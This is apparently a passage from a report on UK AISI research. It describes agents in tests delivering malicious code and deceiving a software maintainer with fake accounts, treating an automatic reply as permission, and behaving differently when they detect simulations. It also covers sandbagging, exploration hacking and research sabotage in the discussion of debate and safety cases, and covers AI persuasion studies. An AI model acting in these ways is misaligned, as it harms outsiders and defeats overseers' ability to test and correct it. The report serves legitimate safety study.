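AISI also built a propensity evaluation to measure how often models attempt such attacks, and first used it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios written by an AI model. In each, an agent faces a difficult hacking challenge with a stated target and seems to have internet access by accident. Most scenarios begin with a summary of failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 simulated the tools, websites and people, so the agent's actions could not affect real people.

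The scenarios were designed to provoke the behaviour, and the safeguards were off, so the rates are useful for comparing models but do not show how often an attack would happen in ordinary use. The table gives the rates from the October study, which applied the test to eight models.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
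| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | under 10% |

The September figures for the OpenAI models were almost the same, at 29% for GPT-6 Astra, 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Some runs ended before the model could get that far, so longer tests might give higher rates. Opus 4.8 ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs.

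A low rate can have different causes. When Opus 5 and the newer Claude models stopped, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its 0% rate may reflect limited skill more than restraint. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also mostly cited practical obstacles when they stopped.

#### Clearer instructions and automatic replies

Souly and colleagues added one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," to the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack. Runs with an attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. This is a large improvement for almost no effort, but 8% is still far too high for an agent with real internet access.

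In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The only reply was a standard automatic message telling it to continue and use its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automatic. The test software is partly at fault, because the message, which AISI and others use widely, was written to keep agents working and can easily be read as a yes. An automatic reply that grants no new permissions would be safer.

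OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion, reporting that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI was summarising many kinds of test, while AISI had designed one test to provoke a particular failure. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

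### Does behaviour in simulation predict behaviour outside it?

The July incident allows a rough check, because two of the models in the table also ran with real internet access.

- Mythos 5: 9 of 43 real runs went out of scope (21%), compared with 60% of simulated runs that reached the last stage of an attack
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 real runs (3%), compared with 7% of simulated runs

The simulation ranks the two models correctly and gives a similar ratio between them, about nine to one compared with seven to one in reality. It greatly overstates how often the behaviour occurred, especially as the real figures include actions much less serious than delivering malicious code. The matching order and similar ratio are weak support for using the test to compare models, because one more or one fewer real run by GPT-5.6 Sol would change the ratio substantially, and because AISI designed the simulation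 after the incident, so its results were not a prediction.

Two kinds of awareness could distort the rates, in opposite directions. A model that identifies its surroundings as fake may attack more freely than it would in reality. This is a serious problem for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of its 300 runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its overall attack rate of 32% is consistent with attacks in all of the remaining 33 or so runs or in none of them, so the rate alone is weak evidence of how the model acts when it believes its surroundings are real.

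However, a model that recognises a test of its alignment may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

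AISI recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while it was deceiving a real person. OpenAI also found such statements in 0.76% of its internal use of a model, where the work was real. When a model recognises that it is being tested, a good result deserves less trust than a bad one.

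### American guidance on incidents

In October 2026, CAISSI and two American security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the guidance is meant especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, conditions that closely match those of the British test.

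The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Implicit limits matter here because AISI had not explicitly forbidden what its agents did. Behaviour caused by an outsider's hidden instructions does not count. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The model's attempt to get into AISI's systems before July would have been at least a near-miss, and an organisation following the guidance would have had criteria for recognising it.

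Several of the practices correspond to things that AISI did or failed to do in July:

| Practice | The British incident |
|---|---|
| State the task's scope and limits clearly | The instructions did not rule out deceiving people online |
| Allow only listed sites, through a monitored gateway | Agents had open internet access |
| Limit contact between agents | Agents found and reused what others had left online |
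| Be able to stop agents quickly | All runs stopped within an hour of the alert |
| Verify containment before resuming | The highest-risk tests paused until the new controls were in place |
| Inform affected parties and the public | GitHub and its users heard first, the public a week after discovery |

AISI handled the incident well once it knew about it, and most of its failures were in preparation. The guidance also tells organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their set-up, to rehearse incidents, to open a channel for outsiders to report harm, and to notify the government.

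The guidance is voluntary, and a common scale for the severity of incidents has yet to be developed. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance asks operators to coordinate with the people affected, but it is written for the organisation that runs the agent. A volunteer programmer under pressure from fake accounts has no way of knowing that an AI test is responsible, or whom to call. NIST plans further work on how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

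### Should institutes keep running such tests?

The case against the test is that a public body set up to reduce risk from AI exposed people to an attack without their consent. It removed the safeguards, connected the agents to the internet and did not monitor them. A maintainer prevented a worse outcome by not approving the code, but another maintainer might approve such code if later models are better at deception.

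Stopping government tests would not remove this danger, however, because developers test the same models and have had similar incidents. The public would also lose one of the few testers with no commercial reason to keep quiet about such incidents. The test conditions were also less artificial than they sound, since companies increasingly give agents long tasks with little supervision, and iTnews reports that selected Anthropic customers receive Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

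The decision seems to depend on whether the institutes can learn what they need without open internet access. They can probably measure skill without it in most cases, though some scores will be too low. On propensity, AISI's simulations showed a wider range of deceptive behaviour than the real incident did, without risk to anyone. But AISI knew what to simulate only because of real incidents, and it will learn less from simulations as more models recognise them.

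On balance, the episode supports stricter conditions rather than fewer tests. A sensible rule would be to start in simulation or a closed network, and to connect an agent to outside systems only when staff can say what they will learn from it and can block the agent's actions as it works. AISI's new policy comes close to this. METR's review should help show whether the policy addresses the right causes, since the detailed public accounts so far come from the institute that ran the test and the company that made the model.

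## Experiments on AI persuasion and its influence on people

In the July 2026 incident, an AI agent tried to attack software and also to influence a person. UK AISI's human influence programme studies how far AI can change what people think, feel and do.

AISI says it studies how AI influences people because AI could manipulate large groups and cause social instability, and because understanding influence helps in assessing cyber attacks that begin by tricking someone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) adds that an AI system with the wrong goals could sway the people responsible for auditing it. The programme covers persuasion, deception, emotional dependence and influence that people don't notice.

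The institute studies AI's influence on people through randomised experiments, as in uplift studies, because tests of the model alone would miss most of that influence. An automatic grader can score how well an argument is written, but not whether it changes anyone's mind. People can't report influence they haven't noticed, so researchers have to compare them with similar people who were not exposed to it. Emotional dependence may take weeks to develop and not show in any single conversation. Persuasion is easier to study this way than weapons, because researchers can safely let a model change someone's opinion of a tax and explain the experiment afterwards.

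A change of opinion is not harmful in itself. Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. Researchers who measure only how far opinions move can't tell whether people were rationally persuaded or manipulated.

### The persuasion study in *Science*

The institute's largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025. The team ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They tested 19 language models, from very small open-weight ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, on 707 political positions from left and right.

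Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. Researchers instructed the model to argue for the position using one of eight strategies. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two turns without losing pay.

The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the averages were 60 and 50, the effect would be 10 points. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50, so the effect is not the share of people who changed sides.

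The average effect was about 9 points. The table shows how much each change to the model added.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on successful persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
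| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The reward model is a second AI model that the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. People can run models the size of Llama 3.1 8B on their own computers.

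Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that later training affects a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. Their results support this better for open-weight models than for commercial ones. Persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, the reward model had the same effect as a 29-fold increase for the open-weight models, but only about a 2.5-fold increase for the commercial ones. For the best models, the conclusion depends mainly on a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, probably of equal size, that OpenAI released seven months apart. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but OpenAI has not published what it changed, so nobody outside the company knows which part of the training made the difference.

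Giving facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. Appealing to the participant's moral values and listening at length before arguing both worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Personal data helped little. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and others also received details such as age, gender and party, but no method of using this data added as much as one point. This is good evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by targeting them with their own data. Every model could still adapt to what the participant said in the conversation, so the result doesn't show that tailoring is useless.

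#### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions. But more claims also meant more errors. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

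The most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In each short conversation, they made about 22 claims, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

The errors seem to be a side effect rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the team told a model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones.

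An AI model with web search checked the 466,769 claims, so its errors could have affected these results. Its ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers, but the fact-checkers checked only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o. The AI's ratings are therefore less certain for the newer models, which had the largest drops in accuracy.

### AI against expert persuaders

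The *Science* study did not show whether a skilled person could have been as persuasive as the AI. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared several frontier models with people in text conversations on ten British policy questions. The models outperformed random members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the questions, received about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place did not significantly improve their results.

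The models' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and was only about as persuasive as the coached debaters. This is stronger evidence than the correlation in the *Science* study because the researchers imposed the limit. But the limit also made the messages shorter and slower, so the number of claims may not fully explain the result.

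The rules also favoured the AI somewhat. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, though a campaign worker could do both in real life. Participants did not know their persuaders, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than either a debater or a model.

Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. People therefore can't be relied on to catch a persuasive model's errors, and accuracy depends mostly on those who build and deploy the model.

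Outsiders can reproduce the statistics from published data, but AISI withholds most of the transcripts. They often contain personal details, and someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect.

#### How long the effects last

In the first *Science* experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people rated their opinions again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

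About 85% of the AI's effect had therefore disappeared. The remaining effect is small, but hard to attribute to politeness towards the researchers, which would be unlikely to last for months. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to act on a cause rather than just agree with it. Models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

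The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions, but with so few versions, the data are also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. Comparing strategies gives stronger evidence that the two effects differ. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

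Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. An opinion survey could therefore miss an important political use of AI, getting existing supporters to act.

The study of expert persuaders used donations to measure action, letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Signing a petition takes little effort and the bonus was small, so these results may not carry over to voting or large donations.

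### Would this change an election?

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to swing elections soon because political views are hard to change, people distrust political messages, and campaigns compete for very little attention. AISI's participants were paid to talk to a chatbot, while voters can ignore one. Simon compares the current alarm to earlier exaggerated claims about targeted advertising.

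The difference in attention is large. Suppose 5% of voters each have one conversation that moves their opinion by 10 points, and 15% of that effect remains on polling day.

- Average shift across all voters: 0.05 × 10 × 0.15 = 0.075 points
- The same, if the conversations take place just before the vote: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points

A chatbot that was half as persuasive but reached four times as many people would have twice the total effect. Campaigns would probably gain more from reaching more people than from using a better model.

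A real campaign also has opponents, who can attack the chatbot's credibility. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some Americans that a model was biased against their party before it tried to correct a mistaken belief they held about the economy. The warning reduced the correction's effect by 28%.

The reply to Simon is that small effects can matter if they are cheap and larger than those of existing methods. According to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the effect of video advertisements in the two previous presidential elections. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and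 $100 with traditional methods. The same research found that traditional methods are currently easier to scale, which supports Simon's point about attention.

The objection is weaker for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one each week, so a company that made its chatbot favour one side would not have to compete for their attention. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could go to the companies that supply the models, even if every campaign had equal access to them. They also say that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones.

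AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of malicious mass persuasion with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues have since cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI for two-way conversations with the public. These reports show that the practice exists, but they don't show that it works. Simon is more worried that governments and the media will erode public trust in themselves by using AI carelessly. This would happen slowly, so an experiment lasting a few minutes can't measure it.

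### Influence in everyday use

Most people who talk to a chatbot about politics want information, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this use around Britain's 2024 election by surveying 2,499 people and running randomised trials with another 2,858, who researched political questions with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups gained about the same amount of knowledge.

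This result eases the fear, described in AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that invented or biased answers would mislead voters. A sample of that size, split into two equal groups, could reveal a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, although each separate trial was smaller and so less sensitive. The result is consistent with the *Science* study, in which accuracy fell most when models were instructed or trained to persuade. It suggests that the danger depends more on what people set the chatbot up to do than on the technology itself.

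A chatbot can also mislead people through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2026 AISI reported in *Ask Don't Tell* that the way users phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is. The practical advice, as the title suggests, is to ask the model a question rather than state an opinion. This is easy to do, but it helps only people who know about the problem, and someone who is already sure of a mistaken belief is unlikely to phrase it as a question.

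People may also not know that they are talking to a machine. AISI's RealityTest, a benchmark from June 2026, measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The questions are phrased the way real users ask them, in five languages and in both text and speech. Testing several languages is sensible because the international network found in joint tests that the same model can behave safely in one language and unsafely in another. In an earlier AISI survey of more than a thousand people, most British respondents wanted AI to disclose that it is not human and to refrain from expressing emotions. Disclosure probably protects people's right to know more than it protects them from persuasion, because research so far has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

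Emotional attachment may be the hardest of these influences to detect. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's studies of nearly 100,000 people, Gausen describes experiments that followed users over time. Participants increasingly sought the company of AI while enjoying it less, a pattern that resembles addiction. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots created the strongest attachment, so limiting only the most extreme behaviour would miss the worst cases. Emotional conversations brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

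Gausen argues that companies may cause such harm unintentionally by training models on users' short-term preferences. A feature that users rate highly right after a conversation could leave them worse off months later, and the company would not see this in the ratings.

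## Foundational research: safety cases and the Alignment Project

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. A chatbot that has learned from users' ratings to please people instead of helping them is slightly misaligned. The agents that attacked a real software project during AISI's July 2026 test were more seriously misaligned. UK AISI's alignment team works mainly on the risk that a future system, more capable than its overseers, will do great harm of its own accord.

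### Why good test results are not enough

A test can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't easily show that one is safe. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in a million uses. More runs lower this limit only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They acknowledge that the tests could miss a model that would do so only when it was confident of not being caught. The models in that study could barely tell records of tests from records of real use, but some later models often recognise simulations.

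Testers also have to recognise bad answers. If graders miss subtle errors in a model's work, training on their grades teaches the model to make errors that graders miss. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist until 2026, compared this to the board game Go in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A program that trains only against a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one.

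Tests of today's models are evidence about future ones only if good behaviour carries over. According to Irving, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already believed around 2018 that a model trained to behave well would continue to do so as it grew. Irving's counterexample is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but after its developers taught it poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer objected that more capable models generalise better, and Irving replied that a recent Claude model had mistaken a question about a rental contract for a cyber attack. That is fairly weak evidence, since an unnecessary refusal is much less worrying than a harmful act. But Amodei's optimism also lacks direct evidence, because nobody can yet test a system far more capable than humans.

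### From a safety case to a research problem

The team's answer, set out in *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, is to choose a promising method and write the safety case that a developer would need if the method had worked. Some steps in the argument will have no evidence behind them. The team tries to restate each gap as a precise problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, then looks for specialists in that field to fund. They do not need to understand the whole argument, so many can work at the same time. The team estimates that alignment could take on ten times as many theorists without running out of known problems.

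For example, many methods rely on people to judge small questions, and people are sometimes wrong in predictable ways. "Make human judgement reliable" is too vague to give to a mathematician, so the team defined a more precise problem. They assume that people answer some small, unknown fraction of questions incorrectly. The task is to find a procedure that detects when errors on that fraction of questions could change the final conclusion, and reports uncertainty in those cases. A computer scientist can work on this without any background in AI safety, though a solution would help only if real human errors are as rare as the team assumes.

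The team started with honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general. But an honest system can still be mistaken, so the team does not expect honesty alone to be enough.

### A safety case from top to bottom

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four things a safety case needs: an argument, evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, such as the system being safe enough, rather than a procedure, such as using the best available tests. The scope matters because an argument that holds for a model behind a company's filters may fail once anyone can download the model.

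The most complete worked example is an "inability" argument, which aims to show that a system cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies this kind of argument to hacking. It breaks the main claim into narrower ones until test results can support each directly. It also lists "defeaters", the ways each step could be wrong.

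| Level | Claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | A new type of attack does harm before monitoring detects it |
| Risk model | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a security apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | The most relevant attack methods are secret, so the developer overlooked them |
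| Proxy tasks | The model scores below apprentice level at finding and exploiting flaws | The developer chose tasks on which the model does badly |
| Evaluation | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Attackers have better training data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

If technical non-experts with internet access solve 10% of the proxy tasks, apprentices solve 40%, and non-experts using the model solve 20%, the result supports the claim. Records of the test runs and an independent review make the result more credible. The developer also has to show that it can monitor for new kinds of attack and withdraw the model quickly, which is impossible for an open-weight model.

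A safety case is weaker than its individual claims, because all of them have to be true. If it depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as simply true or false, and suggest adding probabilities later. That seems worth doing, because many safety cases would probably look less convincing with probabilities attached.

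#### Where inability arguments fail

An inability argument stops working once the model has the ability. The template compares models with apprentices, but by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. Nobody can now honestly complete this safety case for the most capable models, so their developers have to argue either that safeguards prevent the harm or that the system can be trusted not to cause it.

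Before that point, the argument may look sound for a time but be false. A model that deliberately does badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, would produce the evidence the safety case needs. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. Their main safeguard is to train the model on correct solutions, which should bring out a hidden skill. This could fail if the model has a better way of solving the task that the solutions don't demonstrate.

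The template also saves work by testing only the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those can't help with harder ones. This assumes that models and people find the same things difficult, but NIST found that the difficulty labels in one science test only weakly predicted which questions were hard for models.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) presents a different criticism, from engineers in older industries. It argues that safety cases in those industries guide decisions throughout a system's life, whereas most work on AI has used them to justify a finished model. This is a fair criticism of the inability template, which is used to decide whether to release a trained model. It applies less to the alignment team's own work, which begins with how to train the system.

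### Debate as a way to supervise stronger systems

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that is too hard for the supervisor to judge directly. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a solution in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, and training rewards the winner. If it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one, both systems should learn to be honest.

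*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example of debate between two AI systems. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute step by step until it concerns only which version of a library the live program uses. A person can check that quickly without reading the rest of the code.

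In theory, two debaters with unlimited computing power, perfect play and the right to cross-examine could lead a judge with little time to the right answer on any problem in NEXP. NEXP is a class of problems whose proofs may take exponentially long to write out and check. Real systems have limited computing power, which causes a serious problem for debate.

#### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes discovered the problem at OpenAI in experiments where people debated physics questions. The dishonest debaters found they could win with a long, complicated argument that had a mistake neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake, which did not persuade the judge.

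For example, suppose someone multiplies two huge primes. A quick test shows that the result is not prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one range does but can't say which.

Prover-estimator debate changes the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the mistake. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until a person can judge the last small claim. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong.

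Suppose that exactly one of an argument's ten steps is false and neither system knows which. Under the old rules, the honest side has to guess which step to challenge and misses nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, the estimator gives every step a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified version with one round, the prover's payoff from saying "too low" is as follows:

- The chosen step is true (90% of the time): a gain of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1
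- The chosen step is false (10% of the time): a loss of 0.9
- Average: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover no longer gains anything from the false argument. If all ten steps are true and the estimator still gives 90%, the prover gains 0.1 every time, so it does better by being honest.

#### What the theorem says

The full result depends on how sensitive an argument is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. In their example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. For a ten-step proof in which every step has to be right, ρ is 10.

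For a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, they prove two things:

- On almost all questions, an honest prover with a stable argument, whose steps it can answer correctly, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any prover, some estimator can limit the average payoff to P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing.

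A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less reward than an honest one could, so training should push it towards correct answers. The second guarantee holds even if the dishonest prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated. An unstable argument for a true conclusion also loses, so the method is safe but useless for questions whose correct answers rest on such arguments.

The guaranteed payoff can be tiny: 1/256 with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, and 1/10,000 with ρ = 10. The estimator needs a lot of computing to keep its margin of error below payoffs this small. The proof's upper limit on this computing also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each step. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The computing needed in practice could be far below this limit, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

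A related theorem shows that once training reaches an equilibrium, where neither system can do noticeably better by changing its strategy, the prover is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions. For 95% accuracy, ε has to be 1%. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the theorem then requires the prover's arguments to be stable, and their steps answerable, on about 99.996% of questions, which is a demanding standard for arguments about messy research problems.

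The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of its definition of stability. Three of the co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

#### What experiments have found

Methods for supervising superhuman systems are hard to test before those systems exist. One test, called sandwiching, has a non-expert work with a model and measures whether the pair can match an expert. The team warns that models may be unusually easy to align on tasks people can check this way, in which case the test would miss the most important failures.

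*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summed up the earlier experiments. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. The benefit had not carried over to cases where judges and debaters had the same or nearly the same information. This is discouraging, because the supervisor of a very capable system may see all the information and still not understand it.

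The results from 2026 are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues without an opponent, and with judging only the answer, and found that debate helped. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, found that debate improved human judgement in five experiments with 507 people. But in more than 40 experiments with weaker AI judges, most settings showed no comparable gain, and in some the judges became less accurate.

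The difference matters because training would need far more verdicts than people can give, so developers would have to use an AI that imitates a human judge. The human judges' good result is also a little surprising, since participants in AISI's persuasion experiments hardly noticed when a model gave them false information. The judges may have done better because an opponent pointed out the errors.

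Neither study used prover-estimator debate, so they don't test the new theorem. Irving also says that current models can sustain only a few rounds of argument before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that earlier research on four oversight games found that debate worked best for a given gap in skill, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

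#### The safety case for debate and its gaps

Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case for an AI researcher, slightly better than people, that works inside an AI company and might sabotage the company's research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains it through debate. The argument needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. Systems that play well give correct answers.
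3. They remain as accurate in use as they were in training.
4. The few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The largest gap is in the first claim. A system might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide from people. Buhl and colleagues have no reliable way to detect this, but they suggest several ideas, such as training one debater further while the other stays fixed to see whether the rewards change much.

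The second claim requires arguments to be stable and human judges to be free of large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank and expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts. They also point out that a debater could use a word in two senses in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only one part would not notice, and prover-estimator debate has no protection against this.

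For the third claim, the company keeps training the system while it is in use. This makes sense only if a few mistakes do little damage before the next round of training, so the fourth claim limits the argument to low-stakes work, where no single error could be catastrophic. A system that is right 99.9% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 100,000 steps. If the mistakes are random, most will probably be harmless, but a system that could choose when to fail might use all 100 for one purpose. The safety case therefore assumes the worst about each error.

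Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument for safety this way yet. Their sketch is more useful as a list of what is missing. The team has since asked outside researchers to work on several of these gaps and on "unexploitable search", a way to stop a system from choosing whichever of many acceptable answers serves a hidden purpose.

### The Alignment Project

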